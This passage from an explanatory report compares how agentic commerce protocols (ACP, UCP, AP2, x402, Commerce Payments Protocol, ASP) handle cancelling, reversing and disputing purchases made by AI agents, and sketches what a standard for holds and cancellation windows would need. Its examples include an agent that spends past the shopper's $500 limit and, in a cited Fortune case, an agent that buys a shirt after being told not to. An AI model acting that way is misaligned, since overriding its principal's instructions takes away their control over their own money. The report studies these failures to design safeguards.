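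The shopper in the earlier example told an agent to buy a laptop for under $500. Suppose the agent opens a checkout for a $900 laptop at 10:00 and places the order at 10:05, and the shopper notices at 10:20. The shopper's options depend on which protocols the agent and the shop used, and one purchase can involve several. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) and the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) handle the order. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the shopper agreed to. x402 and the Commerce Payments Protocol move the money using blockchain tokens.

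### Agentic Commerce Protocol

Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created ACP, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. In Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout*, the reference page for shops, a purchase takes place inside a "checkout session":

1. The agent creates a session with the laptop and the delivery address. The shop replies with the price, tax and delivery options, and can include a link to its return policy.
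2. The agent can change the session, for example to choose slower delivery.
3. The agent completes the session by sending a payment token, a code that stands in for the card details. The shop takes the payment and creates an order.

The protocol's cancel call works only on a session that the agent has not completed. At 10:03, the agent could have used it to drop the purchase, and the shop would have released any stock it had set aside. At 10:20, the same call would return error 405, "Method Not Allowed". The shop's reply to a completed purchase identifies the order and links to a web page about it, so the shopper would have to go there or contact the shop to cancel.

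An agent can also misinterpret the error. Suppose it tries to complete a session to buy a laptop, gets no reply, and sends a cancel call. Error 405 means that the session is "already completed or canceled", so the agent can't tell from the error whether the shopper has bought the laptop. It has to retrieve the session and read its status to find out. If it instead assumes that the session was canceled and buys the laptop elsewhere, the shopper could end up with two.

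Later versions do not appear to have added a way to cancel orders. Stripe's overview of the protocol links to the version of 17 April 2026. It lists automatic updates that the shop can send after a purchase, about confirmation, shipping, delivery and refunds, but no request to cancel. The overview could leave out a minor feature.

ACP also matters less than it did. It used to power checkout inside ChatGPT, but Lumar's *ACP*, last checked on 17 November 2026, describes its adoption as "early pilots" and receding. The April version introduced a file that a shop can publish to show support for the protocol, but when Lumar looked in October, it found no shop or platform serving one.

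### Universal Commerce Protocol

UCP has broader support. Google, Shopify and Stripe sit on its governing council, and people from Amazon, Meta and Microsoft have joined its technical council, according to Universal Commerce Protocol's *Announcements* (2026). The latest release is dated 25 August 2026. UCP's designers also intend it for purchases between companies, so it could in principle be used for the server order.

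Before an order is placed, UCP works much like ACP. The agent opens a checkout session and can cancel it until it completes the purchase. If the agent does nothing, the session expires after six hours unless the shop sets another time, according to Universal Commerce Protocol's *Schema Reference*. An open session does not necessarily reserve the item. In a GitHub discussion about adding appointments to UCP, a contributor called hari-lgtm notes that the stock count changes only when an order is complete. Another customer could therefore buy the last laptop while the session is still open.

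The shopper also gets a chance to notice the $900 price before the order is placed. Universal Commerce Protocol's *Checkout Capability* requires the shopper to finalise the checkout by hand on a trusted screen, unless the shop and the agent's platform both support the AP2 extension. Without that extension, the agent could not have placed the order at 10:05 by itself.

#### The order record

Once the order exists, the shop keeps a record of it in a standard format, which Universal Commerce Protocol's *Order Capability* defines. The record lists the items, the delivery promises, the shipping events and any "adjustments", such as refunds, returns and cancellations. If the shop agreed to cancel the laptop at 11:00, the record might change like this (leaving out tax and delivery charges):

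| Part of the record | At 10:05 | After the cancellation |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity originally ordered | 1 | 1 |
| Current quantity | 1 | 0 |
| Quantity shipped | 0 | 0 |
| Status of the laptop | Processing | Removed |
| Adjustments | None | Cancellation, completed, −$900 |

The laptop stays in the record after the cancellation, so engineers would call this compensation rather than rollback. The specification recommends that shops add new adjustments and leave old ones unchanged, but a shop that keeps no history may overwrite them. An agent that checks the record only once may therefore miss that a refund was pending for a week before it went through.

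Each adjustment has a status of pending, completed or failed, and can include an amount and a free-text reason. The type of adjustment is also free text, so a shop can use its own word for a cancellation. According to Shopify's *About orders*, agents on an older version of UCP receive "order_cancel", while those on newer versions receive "cancellation". A shop can also report a cancelled shipment as a separate event, which does not by itself mean that it has cancelled the order.

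#### Can the agent ask for a cancellation?

The specification defines a permission called "order:manage", which covers "cancellation, returns, and other modifications". The only operation the same page defines for agents is Get Order, which reads the record. For anything else, the specification refers agents to the shop's own order page. This is confusing, because a shopper could reasonably grant the permission and expect the agent to be able to cancel the laptop order.

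So at 10:20 the agent has no standard UCP message for requesting a cancellation. A shop could add one in its own extension, but the agent's developer would have to support each shop's version separately.

Shopify's *Order MCP*, a live system, gives agents a single tool, get_order, which returns the current record of an order that the same agent placed. Shopify also sends the agent's platform an update whenever the order changes. When Shopify adopted the August release of UCP, it said that the set of capabilities it supports had not changed.

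Shopify's records show only changes that are final. If a shopper asks for a cancellation on the order page at 10:20 and the shop's staff deal with it at 15:00, the agent sees an ordinary order until then. It can't tell whether the shop is considering the request, has refused it or never received it. A refund through a slow payment processor can take up to another 24 hours to appear. Shopify also currently leaves the field for an adjustment's reason empty.

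An agent that can operate a web browser might work around the missing message by opening the order page and clicking through it as a person would. In the EU, it might find the withdrawal button that shops must now provide. But using the page is slower and less reliable than sending a standard request, and the shop may require the shopper to sign in.

The missing request to cancel an order would not be hard to define. A small independent proposal, the Open Commerce Protocol, includes one. Booking.com's *Cancel reservations and insurance policies v3.2* describes a more developed version for its partners. The partner's software retrieves the order, checks whether the customer can cancel and for what fee, submits the cancellation, and confirms that it went through. Booking.com can offer this partly because it runs the system and sets the format for every partner. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic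 Commerce*, an outline of how a shop might serve agents, includes calls to cancel a cart and start a return but none to cancel an order.

The most likely reason for the gap in UCP is commercial. The Universal Commerce Protocol overview promises shops that they will "retain control" and keep full ownership of their customer relationships. A shop may prefer to bring an unhappy customer to its own page, where it can offer an exchange or store credit. It also has to check whether the laptop has left the warehouse, which a person may still do by hand. These concerns are a better argument against automatic cancellation than against letting agents send a standard request, because the shop would still decide whether to cancel, as the seller does with Peppol's cancellation message.

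#### A snapshot of the terms

UCP can help a shopper show what the shop promised. A shop may attach its policies to the checkout and save a snapshot of them in the order. Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days when the agent buys the laptop, then shortens this to 14 days a week later. The snapshot would show that the 30-day policy applied to this order, whereas a link to the shop's return page would lead to the new terms.

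But the snapshot is optional, and Shopify's description of its order record does not include it. The draft of the next Universal Commerce Protocol release defines standard policy types for returns, warranties and hotel cancellations, but none for cancelling a shop order before it ships. A shop can define its own type, but an agent that doesn't recognise it has to fall back on the written description.

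The evidence a shopper needs for a return or dispute may also disappear. The specification advises agents' platforms to discard order data once they no longer need it for active purchases, and it lets shops limit how long they provide the data. This is sensible for privacy, but a card dispute can begin months after a purchase. The agent's runtime should therefore save the order and its terms when it buys, and keep them at least until the shopper can no longer return the item or dispute the charge.

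Hotels may need cancellation messages sooner than shops, because travellers often cancel their bookings. UCP's hotel group published a first draft of a booking feature on 25 September 2026. Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists availability, guest details, payment schedules and the booking itself as parts of this draft, but does not list cancelling. The hotel's own terms apply, and the customer must accept them when booking.

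### Agent Payments Protocol

Google announced AP2 in September 2025 for a different purpose, to let a shop or bank know that a person wanted what an agent is buying. It uses digitally signed records called "mandates". The signature lets others check which key signed a record and whether anyone has changed it since.

The first version has three kinds:

- **Intent mandate.** The shopper signs this in advance when the agent will buy without them. It describes what they want and when the permission expires. It can also restrict the agent to certain shops or to refundable items.
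- **Cart mandate.** This contains the exact items and price. The shop signs it to guarantee the offer, and a shopper who is present signs it to accept.
- **Payment mandate.** This goes to the card network and the bank, and shows them that an agent took part and whether the shopper was present.

If the laptop shopper had signed an intent mandate with the $500 limit, a shop or payment company that checked the $900 cart against the mandate could have refused the order. AP2 would then have prevented the purchase, leaving nothing to reverse. This works only if someone makes the check and the mandate states the limit in a form that software can compare with the price.

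If the payment went through anyway, the mandates would be evidence in a dispute. What they proved would depend on the mistake:

| What happened | What the mandates show | Does this help the shopper? |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper set a $500 limit and the agent paid $900 | The agent exceeded its instructions | Yes, but someone still has to be liable for the agent's mistake |
| The shopper approved the $900 cart without reading the price | The shopper accepted the price | No, it helps the shop |
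| The agent bought a slow laptop for $450 | The purchase was within the limit | Probably not, unless the mandate specified the speed |
| The shop sent a different laptop | The shop promised the model in the cart | Yes, it supports a claim that the goods were not as described |

None of these records entitles the shopper to a refund, which has to come from the shop's terms, the card network's rules or the law. In the first row, the shopper could prove exactly what the agent did wrong and still be responsible for it under Visa's rules. UCP's overview describes its AP2 extension as "non-repudiable authorization", which means the shopper cannot later plausibly deny having authorized the purchase.

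AP2's option to require refundable items could help more with reversal. A shopper who is unsure what the agent will choose could sign a mandate that limits the agent to laptops the shop will take back. The right to a refund would still come from the shop's terms, but the agent would look for those terms before buying. The requirement might rule out the cheapest offers, and a shop could still charge for return postage.

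Evidence is also weaker when different companies hold parts of it. In Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of an order through the person's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records can be accurate, but none connects the charge to the instruction.

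Luitel argues that the shop and the payment service need a signed record linking the account, the agent and the task, and a check of the task's limits before each action. Otherwise, the shop may accept an order based only on a login permission that the person gave weeks ago. A mandate can fill this gap only if the shop requires one, because if the shop also accepts orders from agents that are only logged in to a customer's account, the agent in this example can buy the shirt without a mandate.

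A bill that US Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would direct the government's standards agency, NIST, to identify or develop standards for verifying an agent's authority and recording its actions. According to Luitel, the bill does not expressly require the records of different companies to fit together. It is mainly about evidence, so it would leave refunds to other rules.

### x402: immediate payment

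x402, which Coinbase launched in 2025, lets software pay for something during an ordinary web request. The name comes from 402, the code for "Payment Required" in the web's basic protocol. In its simplest form, for an exact amount, it works like this:

1. The agent requests something from a server, such as a news article or a weather forecast.
2. The server replies with code 402, the price and the address to pay.
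3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer that amount and repeats the request.
4. The server, or a company working for it, checks the authorisation and submits it to a blockchain. The server then provides what the agent asked for.

The whole exchange can take a few seconds. The agent can decline to sign in the third step, but once it has signed, the server can take the money. USDC, the dollar stablecoin that x402 payments commonly use, lets a payer cancel an unused authorisation. But the cancellation only works if the blockchain records it before the payment, and a server normally submits the payment at once. Once the blockchain has recorded the payment, the shopper depends on the recipient to send the money back, as with other blockchain transfers.

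This is reasonable for the small purchases that x402 suits best. If an agent pays two cents for a forecast, it cannot give the forecast back, and any dispute process would cost far more than two cents. The risk is greater when the agent makes thousands of such payments by mistake, so the useful control is a spending limit in its wallet. If payment for a $900 laptop were immediate and final, the shopper would have to rely on the shop's goodwill or a legal claim to get the money back.

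### Commerce Payments Protocol: payment through escrow

Coinbase and Shopify published the Commerce Payments Protocol in June 2025 for purchases where the shop needs time to deliver. It uses a blockchain to reproduce much of the card payment lifecycle. A program holds the money in escrow until the shop is ready to take it. An operator, typically a payment processor, submits most of the instructions.

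Suppose the shopper's wallet signs a payment of 900 USDC at 10:05 on Monday. The signed terms name the shop and the operator. They let the operator collect the money for the shop until 10:05 on Thursday, and allow refunds for 30 days.

| Operation | Who can start it | When | What happens to the 900 USDC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | The operator, with the shopper's approval | Before the approval expires | It moves from the shopper to escrow |
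| Capture | The operator | Until Thursday at 10:05 | It moves from escrow to the shop |
| Void | The operator | Any time before capture | It returns to the shopper |
| Reclaim | The shopper | After Thursday at 10:05, if the operator has not captured it | It returns to the shopper |
| Refund | The operator | After capture, within the 30 days | The shopper receives up to 900 USDC from the shop or the operator |

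The program checks each instruction against the terms the shopper approved, so the operator can't send the money to a different shop or extend the deadlines. If the shop goes out of business on Tuesday and the operator stops responding, the shopper can still use reclaim to recover the money on Thursday without anyone's consent.

But the shopper cannot reclaim the money at 10:20 on Monday. Only the operator can void the payment, and it will normally follow the shop's instructions and its own policy. The program also has no information about whether the laptop has shipped, so it cannot stop the operator from capturing the money at 10:06. The protocol has a "charge" operation that authorises and captures the payment in one step, with no period in escrow.

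The operator can use the refund function only during the 30-day refund period, and it doesn't have to refund anyone. Escrow no longer holds the money after capture, so someone has to supply it again for a refund. A shop that has already spent the 900 USDC may be unable to provide it.

A shop could combine this escrow with a cancellation window. The operator can be a program, so its developer could write it to reject any capture in the first 24 hours and to void the payment if the shopper asks during that time. The shopper could then get the money back without the shop's cooperation. The shop would probably wait a day before shipping, and the order would still have to be cancelled in the shop's own system, or the shopper could get both the money and the laptop.

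The table compares the five protocols. For the two payment protocols, commitment means the point at which the payment takes effect.

| Protocol | Before commitment | After commitment | In a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACP | The agent can cancel the checkout session | The shop can report refunds, but the agent has no documented call to cancel an order | The order details may help, but card rules and the shop's terms decide |
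| UCP | The agent can cancel the session or let it expire | The agent can read the order and its adjustments, but has to use the shop's own page to request a cancellation | The order may include a snapshot of the shop's terms |
| AP2 | A shop or payment company can refuse a purchase that exceeds the mandate | No right to cancel or get a refund | Signed evidence of what the shopper and the shop agreed |
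| x402, exact payment | The agent can decline to sign, or try to cancel an unused USDC authorisation | Only the recipient can return the money | No dispute process |
| Commerce Payments Protocol | The shopper can decline to approve the payment | The operator can void or refund it, and the shopper can reclaim uncaptured money after the deadline | The blockchain shows each movement of money, but the protocol appoints nobody to decide |

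## What would a shared standard for holds and cancellation windows have to specify?

A standard message for requesting a cancellation would fill the most obvious gap in the retail protocols. But for software to cancel an order without a person's help, the buyer and seller would also have to agree on the deadline for cancelling, what it costs, and what happens if one side does not reply.

Suppose the marketplace in the server example adopted a standard with a three-hour hold, followed by the 48-hour cancellation window and 3% fee from the first example. The buyer's agent places the hold at 9:00 on Tuesday 8 December and confirms the order at 11:30. The table lists what the standard would have to specify, with a possible answer for each point.

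| What the standard has to settle | Possible answer for the $15,000 server order |
|---|---|
| Which states an order can be in | Offered, held, committed, cancelled or final |
| Who can change the state | The buyer can confirm, release the hold or cancel. Time limits do the rest |
| Whose clock counts | The marketplace's, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) |
| When each period ends | The hold ends on Tuesday at 12:00 and the window on Thursday at 11:30 |
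| What it costs to withdraw | Nothing during the hold, $450 during the window |
| Who can send a cancellation | The agent or a named manager, each with their own signing key |
| What answer the sender gets | A signed reply within a minute, with the time of receipt, the new state and the fee |
| What happens without an answer | An unconfirmed hold lapses. A cancellation that reached the marketplace in time counts even if the supplier never replies |

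### States and transitions

Each company keeps its own record of the order, so both need the same rules for moving it from one state to another.

| From | To | Trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | Held | The buyer asks for a hold | The supplier sets the servers aside |
| Offered | Cancelled | The supplier withdraws the offer, or it expires | Neither side owes anything |
| Held | Committed | The buyer confirms | The order binds both sides |
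| Held | Cancelled | The buyer releases the hold, or it runs out | The servers go back on sale |
| Committed | Cancelled | The buyer cancels within the window | The buyer owes $450 |
| Committed | Final | The window closes | The buyer can no longer cancel by right |

The software should reject any other change. For example, a cancelled order can't become committed again, because the supplier may have sold the servers to someone else. The two companies can still agree on a return once the order is final, but they should record it as a new transaction linked to the first. Otherwise, one company's system could reopen an order that the other has closed.

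Messages can also cross. Suppose the manager releases the hold just as the agent confirms the order, and the confirmation arrives first. The manager expected to withdraw for free, but the order is now committed and withdrawing costs $450. If every message includes the state the sender believes the order is in, the marketplace can detect the mismatch and ask the manager before charging the fee.

The table gives the supplier no way to withdraw the hold after granting it. This is stricter than Peppol, where a supplier can cancel an order it has already confirmed. Giving the supplier the same 48 hours would be more even-handed, but then the buyer could not be sure until Thursday that it would get the servers. A full standard would also need to track quantities, because a buyer that ordered ten servers may want to cancel only three.

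### Clocks and fees

A 48-hour window could start when the agent sends its confirmation, when the supplier receives it or when the marketplace records it. The confirmation should therefore state the exact time the window ends, such as 11:30:00 UTC on 10 December.

Even then, the two companies' clocks may differ. If the buyer's clock is 40 seconds slow and the manager cancels when it shows 11:29:50 on Thursday, the marketplace's clock already shows 11:30:30 and the cancellation is late. Half a minute rarely matters when a person is cancelling, but software may well wait until the last few seconds, so it should be told which clock counts and allow a margin.

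The standard must also specify whether a cancellation has to be sent or received before the window closes. If it only has to be sent by then, the supplier cannot safely ship when the window closes, because a valid cancellation may still be on its way. Requiring receipt avoids this, but a network failure can then make the buyer miss the deadline. Receipt is probably the better rule between two programs, since the sender can expect a reply within seconds and try again if none comes.

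The buyer's agent needs the cancellation fee, or the method for calculating it, before it confirms the order. A fixed percentage is easy to state in advance. If the fee depends on how much work the supplier has done, the supplier's software could quote an amount that stays valid for ten minutes, so it does not rise while the manager decides whether to cancel.

The order and the payment should become final at about the same time. If the agent pays by instant transfer on Tuesday, the buyer can cancel the order on Wednesday but still has to wait for the supplier to send $14,550 back. The marketplace or an escrow program could instead hold the money until Thursday and, if the buyer cancels, deduct the $450 and return the rest.

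### Authentication and acknowledgement

A forged cancellation can do as much damage as a forged order. A competitor that wanted the same servers could forge a cancellation of the buyer's order and then buy the servers itself. Every cancellation therefore needs a signature that the marketplace can check. It must also include the order number and an idempotency key.

The manager should have a separate key, because the agent itself may have failed. If an attacker has hijacked the agent, the manager has to be able to cancel its orders and stop it from cancelling good ones. The marketplace also has to learn promptly when the company withdraws the agent's key, or it will keep accepting messages from an agent that the company has shut down.

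The reply must distinguish between receiving a cancellation and carrying it out, which X12's "acknowledged" code does not make obvious. Four replies would cover most cases:

- **Cancelled**, with the fee and the amount the buyer will get back.
- **Refused**, with a reason from a standard list, such as a closed window or an invalid signature.
- **Pending**, with a deadline for the decision. This should be possible only after the window has closed, when the supplier has a choice.
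- **State mismatch**, with the order's current state.

### When one side does not answer

The standard would have to specify what happens at each deadline if a party doesn't respond. A hold lapses if it isn't confirmed in time. A cancellation sent within the window should take effect when the marketplace receives it, so that the supplier can't block it by not replying. If the request is sent after the window has closed and the supplier doesn't reply, it should be treated as refused, since the supplier may already have shipped the servers.

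A buyer that gets no reply at all still needs to find out what happened. Venkateswaran and Jamwal (2026), in *2-Phase HTTP Protocol for Distributed Transaction Tracking (2PHP-DTT)*, propose a general method for web requests, which they justify partly by the way agents retry when they get no response. Both work at the software company Salesforce. Their method splits a request in two:

1. The agent sends the order with an identifier of its own. The supplier's server saves the order without processing it, and replies with a second identifier and a deadline.
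2. The agent confirms before the deadline. The server then processes the order. Venkateswaran and Jamwal call this the "point of no return", because the server cannot roll back the processing afterwards.

If the agent gets no reply, it can use its own identifier to look up the order before trying again. The buyer's runtime could also recheck the spending limit between the two steps. But the method does not guarantee a hold, because it does not require the server to reserve stock in the first step.

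The method also has a serious weakness as a safeguard, because it stays compatible with existing websites by letting a server that does not recognise the new instructions ignore them and process the request normally. An agent that sent the first message to such a server, expecting a second chance to check, would already have bought the servers. It would find out only when the reply came back without the server's identifier. An agent should therefore confirm that a supplier supports holds before sending anything that could count as an order.

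### The Agentic Settlement Protocol

*Agentic Settlement Protocol*, a draft by Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad dated 31 August 2026, appears to be the most detailed attempt to work out such rules. All three work at XDC AI, which builds payment services on the XDC blockchain. The protocol (ASP) uses stablecoins and a blockchain escrow like the Commerce Payments Protocol's, but connects the escrow to the seller's inventory.

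Without this connection, the two holds can end at different times. The seller might release the servers while the buyer's money is still locked up, or keep them off sale after the buyer has taken the money back. ASP requires the seller's order system to support four operations:

- **Hold:** reserve the item and report when the reservation ends.
- **Commit:** carry out the order, for example by shipping it, and return a reference such as a tracking number.
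- **Cancel:** release the reservation.
- **Refund computation:** work out how much the buyer gets back under the seller's own rules.

A program called a connector sends these instructions to the seller's system. An operator runs the connector and tells the escrow when to pay the seller. Some shop systems can't reserve stock until the buyer has authorised a payment. For those, the operator assumes a short reservation, collects the money, and returns it at once if the real reservation turns out to be too short.

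#### Three deadlines

The seller's system and the blockchain have separate clocks, and no rule can make two independent systems expire at exactly the same moment. ASP therefore sets three deadlines in a fixed order:

- The **issuance deadline** is the last moment at which the connector will tell the seller's system to commit.
- At the **escrow expiry**, the buyer can take back money that the escrow has not paid out.
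- At the **inventory expiry**, the seller's reservation ends.

Between the issuance deadline and the escrow expiry there must be a safety margin, *M*, long enough for the payment to go through. It is the sum of four times: the time the operator needs to send the payment instruction, the time the blockchain needs to record it, the time until the record is final, and the largest expected difference between the clocks, *δ*. The rule is:

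issuance deadline + *M* < escrow expiry ≤ inventory expiry − *δ*

Mohammadkhani and colleagues use 60 seconds for sending, 120 seconds for recording and 30 seconds for *δ*, and put the total at under five minutes. If the blockchain needs another 30 seconds to make the record final, *M* is four minutes. Suppose the supplier in the server order reserves the machines until 17:30 on Tuesday:

| Time | Deadline | What it means |
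|---|---|---|
| 17:25:00 | Issuance deadline | The connector will not start a shipment after this |
| 17:29:00 | End of the safety margin | Payment for a shipment at 17:25:00 should be final by now |
| 17:29:30 | Escrow expiry | The buyer can take back the $15,000 if the supplier has not received it |
| 17:30:00 | Inventory expiry | The supplier can sell the servers to someone else |

If the carrier collects the servers at 17:00, the supplier has its money by 17:04. If the carrier arrives late, at 17:27, the connector does not commit the order, even though the servers are still reserved. The escrow would also reject a payment for a shipment recorded after 17:25. As long as the four time estimates hold, the supplier never ships the servers for a payment that the buyer can take back.

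If the supplier ships at 17:24 and the operator's software then stalls for six minutes, the escrow rejects the late payment, and the buyer can take back the $15,000 while the servers are on their way. ASP makes the operator pay the supplier in this case, so the supplier's remaining risk is that the operator runs out of money. Mohammadkhani and colleagues recommend a generous margin, but a longer margin excludes more sellers, because a system whose reservations last less than *M* cannot use the escrow.

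#### Cancelling under ASP

These deadlines prevent mismatched holds, but they do not give the buyer a right to cancel. The buyer's agent can request cancellation before the supplier ships, but only the operator can release the money early, and the draft sets no deadline for this. If a manager noticed the mistake at noon and asked for a cancellation, but the operator did nothing, the buyer would have to wait until 17:29:30. By then the supplier would probably have shipped the servers.

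If the buyer asks to cancel after the supplier ships, the supplier's system returns a refund quote. If the buyer accepts the quote, the operator pays exactly that amount. ASP relies on the supplier to calculate the refund honestly. By default, the buyer has at least 30 days to get a refund through the escrow, though the law may require refunds after that period.

The refund comes first from the supplier's money in the system, then from a pool the operator maintains if that is not enough. To limit its exposure, the operator counts each offer against the supplier's limit as soon as it issues the offer. If it waited until payment, a supplier with $90,000 of its $100,000 limit in use could receive a hundred $1,000 orders at once and reach $190,000.

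ASP also has a careful rule for silence. If the supplier's system does not answer an instruction to commit, the operator must not simply repeat it, because that could ship the order twice. It has to ask for the status of the reservation:

- If the system has committed the order, the operator pays the supplier.
- If the reservation still stands, the operator can try again until the issuance deadline.
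- If the reservation has ended, the operator returns the buyer's money.
- If the system still gives no clear answer, the operator keeps asking until the issuance deadline and then returns the money.

The last rule protects the buyer, but the supplier may have shipped the order while its system was unreachable. The operator would probably have to cover that loss too.

#### Trust in the operator

As in the Commerce Payments Protocol, the operator decides when to pay the supplier. If the operator pays for servers that never shipped, the buyer has to challenge the payment and ask for a refund. The buyer has about 24 hours to do this for shipped orders and 72 hours for custom orders, for which the seller's own signed statement triggers the payment. For freelance work, the escrow pays only after the buyer accepts the result or an arbiter decides.

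For a shipped order, the connector signs a receipt stating that the supplier's system reported a shipment. Mohammadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that the receipt records what the connector asserted and when, but does not show that a carrier collected anything. A false receipt would still be useful evidence against the operator. In the planned first version, the operator is XDC AI, so the company proposing the standard would also hold its most trusted role. Other companies might reasonably want an operator that is independent of both sides and of the protocol's designers, much as traders rely on an exchange.

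The draft reports no measured results. The arguments that the protocol is safe are informal, and a computer check of two of them is still planned. Mohammadkhani and colleagues intend to run thousands of test orders with deliberate faults, such as an operator that crashes just before it pays, and to have a second team build the protocol independently. Until then, nobody knows how often real delays would exceed the four or five minutes the design allows.

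### Windows along a supply chain

ASP coordinates one buyer with one seller's order system. Most sellers also buy from suppliers, and the cancellation window a seller offers its buyers may not match the one its suppliers give it.

Suppose the server supplier gives its buyer 24 hours to cancel and needs two hours to process a cancellation. It has to order extra memory for the servers from a parts company that allows only 12 hours to cancel. If the buyer orders at 9:00 on Tuesday, it can cancel until 9:00 on Wednesday, and the supplier may not be ready to cancel the memory until 11:00. The parts company's 12 hours must still be running then, so the supplier cannot safely order the memory before 23:00 on Tuesday, 14 hours after it received the buyer's order.

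In general, if the buyer's window is *B*, the processing time is *P* and the parts company's window is *S*, the supplier has to wait at least:

*B* + *P* − *S* = 24 + 2 − 12 = 14 hours

If the result is zero or less, the supplier can order at once. Otherwise, it must either wait or carry the risk of a late cancellation. If it ordered the memory at 11:00 on Tuesday, it could cancel only until 23:00. With two hours allowed for processing, a cancellation from the buyer between 21:00 on Tuesday and 9:00 on Wednesday would leave the supplier with memory it might not need.

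The table shows how the wait changes if one of the terms is different.

| Change | How long the supplier has to wait |
|---|---|
| None | 14 hours |
| The supplier processes cancellations instantly | 12 hours |
| The supplier gives the buyer only 10 hours | No wait |
| The parts company allows 26 hours | No wait |
| The parts company allows no cancellations | 26 hours |

Faster software saves only two of the 14 hours, because most of the wait comes from the difference between the two windows.

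In a longer chain, the waits add up. Suppose the parts company needs one hour to process a cancellation and buys memory chips from a firm that allows four hours. The parts company then has to wait 12 + 1 − 4 = 9 hours before it orders the chips. The chip order goes out 14 + 9 = 23 hours after the original order. As long as every company has to wait, the parts company's own window cancels out of the sum, and the total is:

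buyer's window + all processing times − last supplier's window = 24 + 3 − 4 = 23 hours

If the parts company allowed 20 hours instead of 12, the server supplier would wait six hours and the parts company 17, still a total of 23. A longer window in the middle of the chain moves delay to another company without reducing the total.

Companies can avoid the delay by keeping parts in stock. The server supplier could also place a hold on the memory until 11:00 on Wednesday and confirm it only if the buyer has not cancelled. The parts company then could not sell that memory to anyone else for up to 26 hours. At a minimum, a standard should require every order to state exactly when its cancellation window ends and the longest time the seller needs to process a cancellation. The supplier's software could then calculate the wait before it promises the buyer a delivery date.

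### Clearance periods and mutual confirmation

For marketplaces where several companies use agents, Reid and colleagues propose simpler controls. They do not report tests of any of them.

A **clearance period** delays a transaction so that the principals have time to intervene before it takes effect. It comes before commitment, whereas a cancellation window comes after. The standard would have to specify whether the supplier can also withdraw during it. If so, the supplier might drop the buyer for a better offer. If only the buyer can withdraw, the clearance period works much like a free hold, which the buyer could abuse.

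**Mutual confirmation** means that both agents state the terms in a structured form before either commits. Reid and colleagues give an example of an error this could catch. A buyer's agent orders coffee, giving the quantity as 18 and the delivery date as 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The message is correctly formatted, and neither agent has a reason to object.

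If both agents only repeated "18" and "03-07-2026", their confirmations would match and the error would remain. The confirmation has to state the unit and write out the month, so Reid and colleagues also want marketplaces to define important terms. In the server order, both agents would correctly confirm a price of $15,000, so confirmation would help only if the buyer's runtime compared the price with the current limit or a manager read the confirmation.

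Reid and colleagues suggest including cancellation windows for high-value commitments in the same agreement that names arbitrators and sets the rules for evidence. They see these windows partly as a remedy for deceptive bargaining by an agent.

All of these controls take time, and reviews by people also require labour. If a company's agents place 300 orders a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, checking them all takes 25 hours of work a day. If only six of the orders are above $10,000 and the company reviews just those, checking takes half an hour a day. Reid and colleagues likewise suggest that companies define which actions are important enough for a person to stop and check.

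A clearance period takes no staff time unless someone looks at the order, but how much the delay matters depends on what the agent is buying. Four hours make little difference to servers due next week but could be far too long for space on a truck that leaves this afternoon. A marketplace would therefore need different periods for different goods, and probably a way for both sides to waive the period when the buyer's manager has already approved the order.

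Delays can also help a marketplace as a whole. If thousands of shopping agents switch to a seller that cuts its price slightly, then switch away when it raises the price, demand could swing widely. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing such swings with mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade. Such a delay would have to apply to everyone, so the parties could not waive it.

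### What standards bodies are doing

No major standards body appears to have a project on holds or cancellation windows for agents. However, in January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked how far companies had implemented "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" for unwanted actions, in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). It also asked about the risks of dealing with counterparties, including other agents. NIST listed the question that mentions rollbacks, but not the one about counterparties, as a priority for respondents with little time.

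The request and the responses were both about security. According to the abstract of *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. The abstract does not mention rollback. In February, NIST promised support for industry standards and open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, which does not mention cancellation.

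The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 it held a session to coordinate with other bodies on communication between agents. The Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* describes a focus on how agents that use different protocols can find each other and work together.

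In July, participants met in Vienna to consider forming a working group on agent communication. *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability* (Hayes, 2026) reports that the IETF chartered the group but that participants rejected its initial scope by 124 to 38. The report of a charter seems premature. According to the draft minutes, *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (IETF, 2026), the show of hands was not binding and the organisers still had to confirm the result on a mailing list. According to the IETF chairs' slides, the proposed scope covered the agents' session and a general framework, and left related topics to other groups.

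The proposal by Venkateswaran and Jamwal is also on the IETF's website, but it is an individual draft that the IETF has not adopted. It expires on 22 January 2027 unless they renew it.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a community group on agent protocols. The subject lines in W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by subject* (2025) concern meetings and ways for agents to communicate, and the only cancellation in them is of a meeting. The Linux Foundation hosts A2A, whose cancel message stops only unfinished tasks. According to Mohammadkhani and colleagues, the foundation also took over x402 in July 2026.

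Reid and colleagues describe a related gap in handling failures that spread across several platforms. Stopping one might require marketplaces, identity providers and registries of AI models to pause or roll back together. In August 2026, they wrote that no standards body had brought the operators together to plan this, and that it was unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it halted other companies' business.

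Extending an existing commerce protocol may be quicker for ordinary orders than starting a new project at one of these bodies. UCP already has a shared order record and a permission that mentions cancellation. Its members could add a cancel request, a deadline for the reply and a standard list of reasons without settling how all agents should communicate.

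## Can software read and apply the cancellation terms of a contract?

Software could easily apply the 48-hour window and 3% fee in the last section because they were already numbers. Most cancellation terms are sentences that lawyers wrote for people to read. Someone can turn such a sentence into data, but they have to settle several questions it leaves open, and the other party has to accept the same answers.

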